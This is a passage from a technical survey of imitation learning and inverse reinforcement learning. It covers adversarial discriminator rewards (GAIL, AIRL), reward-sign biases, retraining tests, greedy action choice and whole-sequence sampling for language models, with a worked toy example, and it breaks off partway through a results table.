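| B, leave | 85 | 250 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Leaving gets the lowest output against the coin-tosser but the highest possible output against the second learner, because the expert sometimes left and this learner never does. Yet leaving gives no reward, and the second learner already gets 1.8 per run, more than the expert's average of 1.42. The discriminator's output measures whether the learner takes an action less or more often than the expert, so using it as a reward would push the second learner towards the expert's mistakes.

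When the learner's visits match the expert's, m equals n and D is 1/2 for every pair. An entropy bonus would keep the learner from matching the expert exactly, so D would differ slightly from 1/2, but Ho and Ermon used one on only one of their tasks. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward because a perfect one ends up giving the same output for every pair.

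Ho and Ermon prove that, with the best discriminator, the learner minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its visits and the expert's. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is 0 only if they are equal. The proof doesn't require the expert to be maximising anything, so GAIL could imitate someone who waits out of habit just as well.

Oleg Arenz and Gerhard Neumann, in their 2020 paper on non-adversarial imitation learning, explain such rewards without an opponent. The idea is easiest to see with another measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(p ∥ q), which is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. For any new policy,

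KL(new ∥ expert) = the new policy's average of log(old ÷ expert) + KL(new ∥ old)

where each word stands for that policy's density of state–action pairs. A discriminator trained on the old policy supplies the first term, since log D − log(1 − D) is the log of the expert's density divided by the old one. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the old policy. If a new policy makes the sum smaller than it was for the old policy, the new policy is closer to the expert by exactly that amount. The discriminator's output is therefore a correction to one particular policy, and it is out of date once the policy has changed. Arenz and Neumann show that AIRL, an adversarial method described below, is an instance of their non-adversarial approach.

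### Rewards that favour staying alive or ending early

Researchers convert D into a reward in several ways. All of them increase with D, but they differ in sign. Suppose the learner has matched the expert in the worked problem, so that D is 1/2 everywhere, and someone trains a new agent on the frozen result:

| Reward | Value at each step | Return from waiting, then either action in B | Return from taking | New agent's choice in A |
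|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.693 | 1.317 | 0.693 | Wait |
| log D | −0.693 | −1.317 | −0.693 | Take |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |

The same uninformative classifier gives three different results. The first reward is never negative, so it favours longer runs, and the second is never positive, so it favours shorter ones. The agent that waits has learned nothing about the task, and in B it gets the same total reward whether it collects or leaves.

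Kostrikov and colleagues show that the reward's sign can mislead a learner even when the discriminator is informative. In their example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. A learner takes the same route but returns once to the first state before finishing. The best discriminator gives 1/2 for the step from the first state to the second, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back, which the expert never took. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, these steps earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. At a discount of 0.99, the expert's run has a return of 1.78 and the run with the detour has 2.44, because stepping back lets the learner collect the 0.693 a second time. The direct route has the higher return only if the discount is below about 0.73.

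A positive reward can also make a method look better than it is. If the task is to keep a robot upright, any positive reward at every step encourages the right behaviour, whatever the discriminator has learned. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that good performance on such tasks is therefore hard to attribute to the learned reward.

AIRL uses log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, which can be positive or negative. But with the best discriminator, the average reward over the learner's steps is −KL(learner ∥ expert), which is negative until the learner matches the expert. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner and most of the learner's rewards are negative, so the learner often learns to end its runs early instead of imitating the expert.

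To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of a run as a state in which the agent stays forever, and have the discriminator learn a reward for that state too. In the matched case above, every run would then earn 0.693 per step forever, for a discounted total of 0.693/(1 − 0.9) = 6.93, so the agent would no longer prefer to wait. The imaginary steps in Knox and colleagues' experiments served the same purpose.

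*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) objects that some tasks can end in several ways, not all of them successful. Kostrikov and colleagues represent every ending by the same state, so a robot that reaches its destination and one that crashes can receive different rewards only in the steps before the ending.

### How AIRL keeps what GAIL loses

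Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) so that some information about the expert remains when D reaches 1/2. They give the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the learner's current policy gives to the action. This number is known, so training adjusts only f. To find the best f, note that D/(1 − D) equals exp(f)/π, and that for the best discriminator it also equals the expert's density divided by the learner's. Each density is the frequency of the state times the probability of the action in it. The learner's action probability cancels, which leaves

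f(s, a) = log(expert's probability of a in s) + log(expert's visits to s ÷ learner's visits to s)

With the coin-tosser as the learner, f in state A already equals the expert's log-probabilities, −1.251 for taking and −0.337 for waiting. In B both values are 0.356 too high, because the expert reaches B 714 times in 1,000 and the coin-tosser 500 times. When the learner matches the expert, they visit each state equally often, so the second term is zero. D is then 1/2 everywhere, but f equals the expert's log-probabilities, which are the soft advantages if the expert is soft-optimal at temperature 1.

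As a reward, these numbers would still make an agent wait in the changed problem, where waiting ends the run. Fu and colleagues therefore call the advantage an entangled reward and split f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to be the reward and can depend only on the current state. The other two terms are potential-based shaping with potential h, meant to absorb everything about later steps. After training, one discards h and keeps g.

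The split works under certain conditions. Suppose the true reward r depends only on the state, nothing is left to chance in the dynamics, and training has reached its end. Then f equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the expert's soft state value. Setting the two expressions for f equal and rearranging gives

g(s) − r(s) + V(s) − h(s) = γ (V(s′) − h(s′))

The left side doesn't depend on the next state, so V − h must be the same for any two states that can both follow s. Fu and colleagues call such states linked, and also count states as linked if a chain of links connects them. If all states are linked, V − h is constant, so g equals r plus a constant.

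The worked problem fails the first condition because its rewards depend on actions. It would meet that condition if taking led to a state T with a reward of 1, collecting led to a state C with a reward of 2, and leaving led to a state L with a reward of 0, with the run ending after each. It would still fail the last condition. T and B are linked because both can follow A, and C and L are linked because both can follow B, but nothing connects the two pairs. AIRL could therefore subtract 1.5 from g and h in both T and B and add 1.35 to g in A without changing f on any step. The learned reward for T would then be −0.5, and if waiting ended the run with no reward, an agent trained on g would wait. Letting the agent stay put in every state would link all the states, and Fu and colleagues suggest an addition of this kind as one way to meet the condition.

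### AIRL in changed environments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state gave a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. When they replaced the dynamics with new random ones, a policy trained on the recovered reward did as well as one trained on the true reward. A policy trained on the reward from the unrestricted version did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

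"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" then tests two larger tasks. In one, a maze, a moved wall blocked the demonstrated route. New agents reached the goal consistently only when trained on rewards from the state-only version of AIRL. GAIL's policy, used without retraining, scored −29.9, and an older adversarial method that judges whole runs scored about −41.

In the second task, the expert was a four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of its legs. An agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn round and crawl on its other two legs, which no recording had shown, and scored 130.3. GAIL's old policy scored −58.8 and the whole-run method about −44, and no agent from either method moved forward. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice the score of the agent trained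 on AIRL's reward.

Restricting the reward to states can lower scores in an unchanged environment. With 50 demonstrations of Half-Cheetah, the unrestricted version scored 1,840, slightly above the expert's 1,811, while the state-only version scored 892. Half-Cheetah's true reward depends on the action and the next state as well as the current one, so it doesn't meet the condition. The loss was smaller on the intact ant, where the state-only version scored 1,089 and the unrestricted version 1,239. Someone who doesn't know the true reward can't easily tell in advance whether their task meets the condition.

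### Training a new agent from scratch

Most papers on adversarial imitation report how well the learner performed after training. A retraining test instead freezes the learned reward and trains a new, randomly initialized agent on that reward alone. If the new agent fails, the original learner's success must have depended on more than the final reward. The original learner was trained on a sequence of rewards, each computed for its policy at the time.

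*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains why older methods had less trouble with this test. Classical IRL solves a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward, so every candidate goes through something like retraining. GAIL and AIRL take only a small policy step per round, which takes much less practice but doesn't guarantee that each reward has been tested this way.

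Sapora and colleagues gave their learners 100 expert runs of simulated robots and used a version of GAIL whose discriminator takes only states as input. They then trained new agents on the final reward in the same environment. In Ant, the new agents ended with a negative true return. In Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they stopped improving well below the expert's level. Sapora and colleagues didn't test AIRL directly in this comparison, but they put it in the same class of methods.

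Across the states the learner visited, the correlation between the final reward and the true one was −0.02 for the standard method and 0.14 with five learners and five discriminators. GAIL's correlation was much higher in the IQ-Learn experiments, but those compared total rewards over whole runs.

Three changes made retraining work much better, and Sapora and colleagues call the result IRL++:

- The discriminator trains on runs from all the learner's past policies, instead of only the latest.
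- Several discriminators, each paired with its own learner, supply an average reward.
- From time to time a learner starts again from random settings, less often as training goes on.

In the worked problem, suppose the expert is strictly optimal and the learner, which began by tossing coins, now matches it. The latest runs contain no examples of taking or leaving, so the current data doesn't determine the discriminator's outputs for those actions, and they can drift. With the first change, the discriminator also trains on an equal number of the old coin-tossing runs, and its best outputs are 0 for taking and leaving, 0.57 for waiting and 0.62 for collecting. These outputs would still steer a new agent correctly, but they come from comparing the expert with a mixture of past learners and are no closer to the true payments than before.

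The random restarts seem to have mattered most. Adding only the restarts to the standard method with five learners raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.63, and the full set of changes raised it to 0.67. Removing the restarts from the full set lowered the correlation to 0.25. A larger reward network also made the correlation worse, so the failures didn't happen because the network was too small to represent the reward.

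Retraining on the improved reward was still slow in some tasks. EvIL adds a potential-based shaping term to speed it up, and finds the term by evolution. In each of 300 generations, it trains a new agent with each of 64 random variations of the potential, then shifts the potential towards the variations whose agents learned fastest. New agents then matched or exceeded the expert in Hopper and Humanoid, and in Ant they scored thousands of points more than agents trained on the standard reward.

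Sapora and colleagues also tried the expert's learned value function as the potential, but it slowed training in three of the four tasks. They suspect it was accurate only in states a good policy visits, whereas a new agent visits quite different ones at first.

Sapora and colleagues repeated the retraining in two kinds of changed environment. In the first, 5% of the agent's actions were random. In the second, the robots had limbs of different lengths. In both, EvIL beat IRL++, which beat behaviour cloning. EvIL requires a very large amount of practice, since every candidate potential needs its own agents. They recommend it only where a simulator that takes little compute to run is available.

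Rewards from EnergyFlow and LFIRL, which are non-adversarial methods, have done better on tests like this one. Both methods learn rewards by regression on fixed data, so the rewards were not trained to correct a learner that was itself changing.

### Retraining on rewards learned from preferences

The same failure occurs when the data are preferences instead of demonstrations. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied the usual procedure, in which a first agent trains on the current reward model and produces new behaviour for people to compare. The preferences in the study were generated from a known reward with a standard model of choice, so the failures can't be due to a poor match between that model and real people.

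In Half-Cheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Longer training made the first agent better and the new agents worse, so anyone who judged the reward by the first agent would have picked the wrong setting. They suspect that a well-trained first agent produces mostly good behaviour, so the comparisons provide little information about the poor behaviour that every new agent starts with.

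A second experiment used a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent rarely went to the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes gave states in that room a high reward by accident. Some new policies did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near 0. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first agent. McKinney and colleagues computed the new policies exactly instead of training them, so the bad results came from the reward, not from a failure to learn.

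The effect of longer training did not clearly appear in the small grids, and McKinney and colleagues caution that their remedies may not work at a larger scale. They also mention an exception, an imitation method by Ni and colleagues whose rewards trained new agents to the expert's level. McKinney and colleagues think a method judged only by its first agent has learned a policy from preferences, with the reward function as an aid, and hasn't been shown to learn a reward.

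### Adversarial rewards for language-model reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) apply the adversarial approach to language models in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The demonstrations are worked solutions to questions, written by people or by stronger models. The discriminator, which they call a critic, reads a solution token by token (a token is a word or part of one). It gives the reward log D − log(1 − D) at every token, at every fifteenth token, or only at the last token.

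A critic trained only to separate expert text from the learner's could rely on style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore also count the learner's solution as a good example if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and they add expert solutions with deliberate errors as bad examples. In a test on school mathematics with a small model, leaving out the answer check reduced accuracy from 56% to 31%. The reward's correlation with correctness was 0.18 without the check, 0.47 with it, and 0.54 with the deliberate errors as well.

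When the expert's answer is right, checking for agreement with it is much the same as checking against an answer key. Much of the critic's information about correctness therefore came from the labels, and little came from simply comparing expert and learner, which affects what the method's success can show.

Fanconi and colleagues trained three open models on school mathematics, medical questions and a broad multiple-choice test. The best of the three reward spacings beat supervised fine-tuning, the language-model form of behaviour cloning, in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, though choosing the best of three somewhat favours the method. A reward that checked the answers directly did better still in all nine.

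The spacing of the rewards made a large difference. Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.8% of the mathematics questions correctly after training with a reward at the last token, and 38.4% with a reward at every token. Fine-tuning gave 70.1%. On the multiple-choice test, the learned reward for the same model could rise during training without a lasting gain in accuracy. Fanconi and colleagues found this more often with denser rewards. They attribute it to the critic's mistakes on single tokens, which the learner then trains on.

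In theory, the discriminator's accuracy falls to 50% when the learner matches the expert, but it also does so if the learner has found text that fools the discriminator. Fanconi and colleagues could tell the two cases apart only by checking answers on held-out questions, which requires a measure of success from outside the training loop.

A reward that fails in training can still be useful for choosing among finished answers. The model that had fallen to 38.4% rose to 55.7% when the critic picked the best of 16 attempts at each question. Across all models, tasks and spacings, picking by the critic beat picking at random in 26 of 27 cases. Critics trained on one task or with one model also helped select answers on other tasks and from another model. Selection is an easier test than retraining because the critic only compares existing answers, while a model in training can learn to produce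 whatever the critic overrates.

The critics could also locate errors. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. In the best case, that fall was within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, about 30 percentage points above chance. But the critic had trained on similar deliberate errors in numbers and operators, so the result is weaker evidence that it can locate other kinds of mistakes.

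## Choosing the highest-scoring action at each step, and when that is not optimal

A critic that picks the best of 16 answers compares finished solutions, but most imitation learners use their scores earlier, to choose one action at a time. Greedy choice, which means taking the highest-scoring action at each step, requires no further training and usually no knowledge of where the actions lead. How well it works depends on which function produces the scores.

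### Greedy choice on each kind of score

The table shows where greedy choice leads in the worked problem, starting from A.

| Function | Wait, take | Collect, leave | Greedy run | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | Take | 1 |
| Q* | 1.8, 1 | 2, 0 | Wait, collect | 1.8 |
| Optimal advantage | 0, −0.8 | 0, −2 | Wait, collect | 1.8 |
| Classifier's implied reward | 0.1, 0 | 1, 0 | Wait, collect | 1.8 |
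| Expert's log-probability | −0.34, −1.25 | −0.13, −2.13 | Wait, collect | 1.8 |
| Discriminator, against the coin-tosser | 0.59, 0.36 | 0.72, 0.25 | Wait, collect | 1.8 |
| Discriminator, against a learner that always waits and collects | 0.42, 1 | 0.39, 1 | Take | 1 |

An agent that greedily follows the true reward gets 1 instead of 1.8, even though that reward defines the task. The classifier's implied reward is wrong about three of the four actions, but an agent that follows it greedily still gets the best run. How well an agent performs by greedily following a learned reward therefore doesn't show whether the reward is correct.

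The table omits state values because they don't score actions. The learner can't choose an action in A just from knowing that A is worth 1.8 and B is worth 2. It must also know each action's immediate reward and next state, so that it can compare r + γV(next state), which is Q*. Choosing the action that leads to the best next state would work in A, but this rule couldn't distinguish collecting from leaving, since both end the run. It would also still choose to wait in A if taking gave a reward of 3, even though taking would then be better.

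When scores are log-probabilities, choosing the highest-scoring action picks the expert's most frequent action. Choosing the lowest-energy action does the same. With continuous actions, however, the density may not be highest where most of the demonstrations are. Suppose one driver supplies a tenth of the recordings, with steering angles normally distributed around one value with a standard deviation of 0.01. The other drivers supply the rest, with angles normally distributed around a different value with a standard deviation of 0.2. The density peaks at 4.0 for the first driver and 1.8 for the others, so choosing the lowest-energy action means copying the driver who made only a tenth of the recordings.

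### When the most frequent action beats the expert

In the worked problem, always picking the soft-optimal expert's most frequent action earns 1.8, while the expert averages 1.42. If an expert's mistakes are random and the right action is still the most common one in every state, greedy choice always picks the right action.

Even a soft-optimal expert doesn't always meet that condition, because its soft action values include a bonus for randomness in later actions. Suppose waiting leads to a state with 20 buttons, each of which ends the run and gives no reward. At temperature 1, that state has a soft value of log 20, or 3.0, so waiting is worth 2.7 to the expert, while taking is worth 1. The expert takes only 15.5% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.155. Greedy choice on the log-probabilities always waits and gets a reward of 0. At temperature 0.1, the bonus is small enough that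 the expert prefers taking, so greedy choice is optimal again.

A systematic error by the expert can also make the greedy learner do worse than the expert. Suppose the expert wrongly believes that collecting often fails, and so takes six times in ten. The other four times, the expert waits and then always collects. The expert averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 1.32, while the greedy learner takes every time and earns 1.

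The greedy learner can do even worse when the recordings come from several people. Suppose 40% of the runs come from people who take at once, 25% from people who wait and collect, and 35% from people who wait and leave. The average return of these runs is 0.85. Waiting is the most common action in A, at 60%, and leaving is the most common action in B, so the greedy learner waits and then leaves, for a return of 0. It does this even though the most common run in the recordings is taking at once.

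Sometimes the expert's randomness is useful. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 34% of the time and the other two 33% each is hard to beat. A greedy copy always plays rock, and an opponent who notices will win every round. Randomness can also make up for missing information. Someone looking for keys might open the left drawer first 60% of the time. If the learner sees only two closed drawers and can't remember which one it has searched, a greedy learner keeps opening the left one. In an ordinary Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions, there is always an optimal policy without randomness, but only if the state contains everything relevant and the environment doesn't adapt to the learner.

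### How much an error in the scores can cost

Exact action values are rarely available, so it helps to know how much accuracy greedy choice requires. Suppose every score is within ε of Q*. In some state, let a* be the optimal action and let b be the action with the highest score. Then

Q*(a*) − Q*(b) ≤ (score of a* + ε) − (score of b − ε) ≤ 2ε

because b scores at least as high as a*. One greedy choice therefore costs at most 2ε if the learner acts optimally afterwards. But the learner goes on choosing greedily, so it can lose 2ε again at the next step, discounted by γ, and again at the step after that. The total loss is at most

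2ε + γ 2ε + γ² 2ε + … = 2ε / (1 − γ)

The loss can equal the bound. Suppose a task has one state and two actions, repeated forever, where one action gives a reward of 0.1 each time and the other gives nothing. With a discount of 0.9, always choosing the better action is worth 1. The two action values differ by 0.1, so an error of 0.05 in each can make them tie. A learner that always breaks the tie the wrong way loses the full 1, which equals 2 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.9).

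In the worked problem, the bound is loose because the run soon ends. The action values in state A differ by 0.8, so errors below 0.4 cannot change the choice there. If the learner scores waiting at 1.3 and taking at 1.5, both scores are off by 0.5. The learner then chooses taking and loses 0.8, but the bound on the loss is 10.

A state offset would increase ε without changing any choice, so only errors in the differences between actions matter. This makes the condition easier to meet, but demonstrations still don't supply an ε. For a strictly optimal expert who always waits in A, the value of taking could be 1.7 or −100, so a learner can't calculate how far its score is from the true value. Piot and colleagues give a related bound that uses the Bellman residual, the amount by which a function fails to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. Estimating the residual from recorded steps requires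 the rewards, which demonstrations don't include.

The soft-optimal assumption helps in states the expert visited often. If a soft-optimal expert passed through a state 1,000 times and never chose a certain action, that action is almost certainly worse than the expert's usual choice. In a state the expert never visited, every action has a count of 0, so the model can only extrapolate the scores.

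### High scores are more likely to be overestimates

Greedy choice can often pick a bad action even when scoring errors average 0, because it favors actions whose scores are too high. Suppose an action worth 1 appears often in the demonstrations, so the model scores it correctly. Other actions are worth 0, but the expert never tried them, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each of these scores has only a 2.3% chance of exceeding 1. With ten such actions, the chance that at least one does is 21%. With 100, it is 90%, so greedy choice usually picks an action worth 0.

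Searching over more actions makes the problem worse because it finds larger errors. This matters for robots that search for the lowest-energy action over a continuous range, which contains unlimited possible actions. A learner that samples from a probability model at least picks an action only as often as the probability the model assigns to it.

Training an agent on a learned reward is also a search, over whole policies. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) tested a reward from ORIL, an earlier method that learns a classifier from successful and random runs without further practice in the environment. New agents trained on this reward never succeeded in any of three families of robot tasks. Mu, Liu and Su attribute this to overfitting, which left flaws in the reward that the agents exploited. They don't show the exploitation directly, and they attribute another method's failure on the same tasks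 to a different cause, a lack of guidance early in training.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

A wrong action can also take the learner to states where its scores are less reliable. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each worth 1 if the learner acts correctly, and a cloned policy errs on 1% of the states that the expert visits. If the policy always recovered immediately, it would lose 1 out of 100 on average. If one mistake makes every later action wrong, the policy acts correctly at step t only if it has made no mistakes up to and including that step, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. Its average return is then 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 62.8, a loss of 37.

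Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this effect, known as compounding error, in 2010. For a run of H steps and an error rate of ε, the loss can grow in proportion to εH², and they gave a three-state example in which it does. A common remedy is to let the learner act and have the expert say what to do in the states the learner reaches. With DAgger, the best-known such method, the loss grows in proportion to H if the task is recoverable, meaning that a single wrong action reduces the expected total reward only slightly when the expert takes over afterwards. This reduction is the expert's action value for its own action minus its action value for the wrong one. In the worked problem with an optimal expert, the reduction is at most 2, which comes from leaving instead of collecting.

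Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about plain behaviour cloning. Their learner minimises the negative log-probability of the expert's actions and uses one model for all steps. They assume that the model is able to represent the expert's policy exactly. If the expert never acts at random, the loss relative to the expert is then at most proportional to

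R × log(number of candidate policies) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the run doesn't appear. If longer runs also offer more total reward, the loss grows in proportion to H instead of H².

The improvement comes from looking at whole runs. If the learner reproduces the expert's whole run with probability 1 − δ, it can lose at most δR, however many steps the run has. An error rate of 1% per step allows δ to reach 63% over 100 steps. But the log loss of a run is the sum of the log losses of its steps, so training on it directly controls the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in the run. Foster and colleagues show that δ then shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, regardless of length. They note that the corresponding guarantees for several other losses, including the hinge loss (a form of the large-margin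 criterion), lack this improved dependence on length.

The loss can still grow with H² if the learner needs a separate policy for each step. Quadratic growth is also unavoidable in the worst case if the expert acts randomly and the total reward can grow with episode length, although a condition similar to recoverability removes it. Foster and colleagues also prove that access to the expert during training can't improve on log-loss cloning in general without further assumptions about the set of policies.

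They tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and the video game BeamRider, with rewards scaled so that longer runs weren't worth more. The cloned policy's loss didn't increase with the length of the run, and in BeamRider it fell slightly. Their smaller experiments with text generation gave broadly similar but less clear results. They still expect cloning to be unstable in some real applications, because the model may be unable to represent the expert's policy. Their guarantees compare the learner with the expert, who may be far from optimal, and apply when actions are sampled from the learned probabilities. Always choosing the most probable action gives a different policy, which can be better or worse, as in the examples above.

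### A learned reward that is safe to follow greedily

Mu, Liu and Su propose DrS, which learns a reward by training a discriminator to separate successful runs from failed ones. They argue that, in a simple setting, choosing the highest-reward action at each step leads to the goal. GAIL's discriminator loses its signal when the learner matches the expert, but this one doesn't, because success and failure remain different. However, DrS requires a signal for success, so its reward doesn't come from demonstrations alone. In tasks with several stages, such as grasping a handle and then opening a door, it also uses a signal for each stage and trains a discriminator for each.

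Mu, Liu and Su argue that choosing the action with the highest learned reward in each state follows a shortest path to the goal. Their argument covers a single-stage task with finitely many states, deterministic dynamics and a reward of 1 at the goal. It assumes that the learner has already reached the optimal policy and stores a large but finite number of successful and failed runs. Optimal actions then appear in successful runs, so their learned reward stays above −1, the lowest possible value. Other actions appear only in failed runs, so their learned reward approaches −1.

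For example, suppose collecting counts as success in the worked problem. In A, "wait" appears in successful runs and "take" only in failed ones. In B, "collect" appears only in successful runs and "leave" only in failed ones. Greedy choice therefore waits and then collects. It couldn't do this with the original success signal, which is 0 for both actions in A.

The argument also depends on the runs covering the states and actions well. If successful runs never pass through a state, no action there has appeared in a success. If a bad action appears in neither set of runs, training doesn't push its reward down to −1. Mu, Liu and Su warn against applying the result to their robot tasks, where states and actions are continuous and both the policy and the discriminator may take a long time to converge.

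They also argue that this reward is useful even when the optimal policy is already available, because a new agent can train on it after the environment changes. They tested this by moving the gates on a small map where an agent had to pass through them to reach a goal. New agents trained on the learned reward completed the task, while agents trained on the success signal alone did poorly. The reward function's only inputs were the goal's position, the agent's position and the nine squares around the agent. When a gate was in view, the reward directed the agent through it. When no gate was in view, moving left and moving right had almost equal rewards, so an agent that only chose the highest-reward action would have had little basis for finding the gate.

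On the robot tasks, Mu, Liu and Su learned rewards with some objects and trained new agents with others. For picking up objects, they learned the reward with 74 objects and tested it with about 1,600 others. On two of the three task families, the new agents did about as well as agents trained with hand-written rewards. These results come from training agents on the learned reward, not from choosing the highest-scoring action at each step.

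### Planning scores that send an agent in circles

A small error in learned scores can stop a greedy agent from ever finishing a planning problem. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, trained neural networks to estimate the number of steps to a goal in eight kinds of puzzle, such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels. They trained the networks on small puzzles, without demonstrations, and tested them on larger ones. The dynamics were known, so the agent could look at every possible next state and move to the one with the lowest estimate.

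This greedy policy solved 209 of 269 test problems. When the agent also kept a record of its path and never returned to a state it had visited, it solved 243. Of the 28 parcel problems, it solved none without the record and 17 with it, but those solutions were nearly ten times as long as the shortest ones.

Errors in the estimates can make an agent loop forever between two neighbouring states. Suppose an agent in X can move to Z, which is closer to the goal, or to Y, which is further away. If the network estimates that the goal is 3.2 steps from Z and 3.1 from Y, the agent moves to Y. If X then has the lowest estimate among Y's neighbours, the agent moves back to X and the cycle repeats. The bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) does not rule this out, because without discounting γ is 1 and the denominator is 0.

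Accurate values aren't necessary to avoid such loops. Ståhlberg and colleagues used the weaker condition

V(s) ≥ 1 + the lowest V among the next states

with V equal to 0 at the goal and positive elsewhere. If this holds in every state, each greedy move lowers V by at least 1. The agent can't return to a state it has left, and it must reach the goal in at most V(s) steps. The path need not be the shortest.

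Networks trained on this weaker condition did better than networks trained on the full Bellman equation, which solved 165 problems without the record of visited states and 199 with it. The difference was largest for stacking blocks, where networks trained on the weaker condition solved all 20 problems and those trained on the full equation solved none. Finding the shortest solution is computationally hard in some of these puzzles, so learning exact distances is much harder than learning only to make progress. Both kinds of training included extra terms to keep the estimates between the true distance and twice that distance.

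The failures with parcels came partly from the network's design, which couldn't express some of the necessary relations between parcels, vehicles and cities. After Ståhlberg and colleagues added these relations to the input, the agent solved all 28 parcel problems when it avoided states it had already visited, but still only 4 when it didn't.

### The most probable first word and the most probable sequence

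When a model writes text, each word is an action and the text so far is the state. Greedy choice, which always takes the most probable next word, can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose the first word is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4. Three equally likely endings can follow *a*, so each full sequence that starts with *a* has probability 0.2. Only one ending can follow *b*, so that sequence has probability 0.4 and is the most probable, but greedy choice misses it by starting with *a*.

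This is the same mistake as taking the 1 in the worked problem. If we use log-probabilities as rewards without discounting, a gets −0.51 and b gets −0.92. But every ending after a adds another −1.10, while the ending after b adds 0. The total is therefore −1.61 for each sequence that starts with a and −0.92 for the one that starts with b.

Whether a or b is the better first word depends on what we assume about the writer. If the writer is soft-optimal at temperature 1 with no discount, a sequence's log-probability is its total reward minus a constant. The sequence with b then has 0.69 more total reward than any other, and a is the more likely first word only because it has more possible endings, as with the 20 worthless buttons. But if the three endings after a are different wordings of the same correct answer, that answer has a total probability of 0.6, and the greedy choice of a is correct.

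Programs often look for probable sequences with beam search, which extends several partial sequences and keeps the most probable few. In the late 2010s, machine translation researchers knew that a wider search, which keeps more sequences, could give worse translations. A 2019 survey, *Neural Machine Translation*, shows one English–German model that translated best when the search kept 10 partial sequences. Wider searches found translations with higher probability, but these were too short and scored lower on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

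Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the exact most probable translation of every sentence in an English–German test set. Beam search had missed this translation in most cases, even with a beam of 100. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. By requiring a minimum length, they traced the problem to a bias towards short outputs. For example, a translation of 20 words with a probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of 0.8²⁰ = 0.012, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.02 scores higher. The model had worked acceptably only because beam search failed to find the most probable translations. These results are for translation models of that period, but the most probable sequence can differ from the best one in other models too.

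### Sharpening a whole distribution

A less extreme option is to sample with extra weight on probable text. The usual method is to lower the sampling temperature, which raises each next-word probability to a power above 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a power of 2, the first word is *a* with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. If we instead apply the power to whole sequences, the three that start with *a* have a combined weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, and the one that starts with *b* has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16. The first word is then *b* with probability 0.16 / (0.12 + 0.16) = 0.57.

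Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature at each word generally differs from sharpening the distribution over whole sequences. Lowering the temperature adds up the probabilities of all continuations of a word, then raises the total to a power. Sharpening whole sequences raises each sequence's probability to that power before adding, which favours words with a few very probable continuations. As the power grows, the first method approaches greedy choice, which takes the most probable word at each step, and the second approaches choosing the most probable sequence.

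*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that must work out 2 + 2 and can either guess at once or make a plan first. The model is more likely to start by guessing, but guessing gives the right answer only 55% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes it guess more often, while sharpening the distribution over whole sequences makes it plan more often.

Nobody can list all possible texts to compute the sharpened probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate them by repeated revision. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random position, rewrites everything from there and decides whether to keep the new version. In the example with a and b, suppose the power is 2 and the program rewrites from the start using the model's own probabilities. It always accepts a change from a to b, which doubles the sequence's probability, and accepts a change from b to a,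 which halves it, half the time. From a, it moves to b with probability 0.4, and from b it moves to a with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In the long run it is at b for 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 57% of the time, which matches b's sharpened probability.

They tried the method on three small language models, with a power of 4:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Whole-sequence sharpening | Reinforcement learning |
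|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
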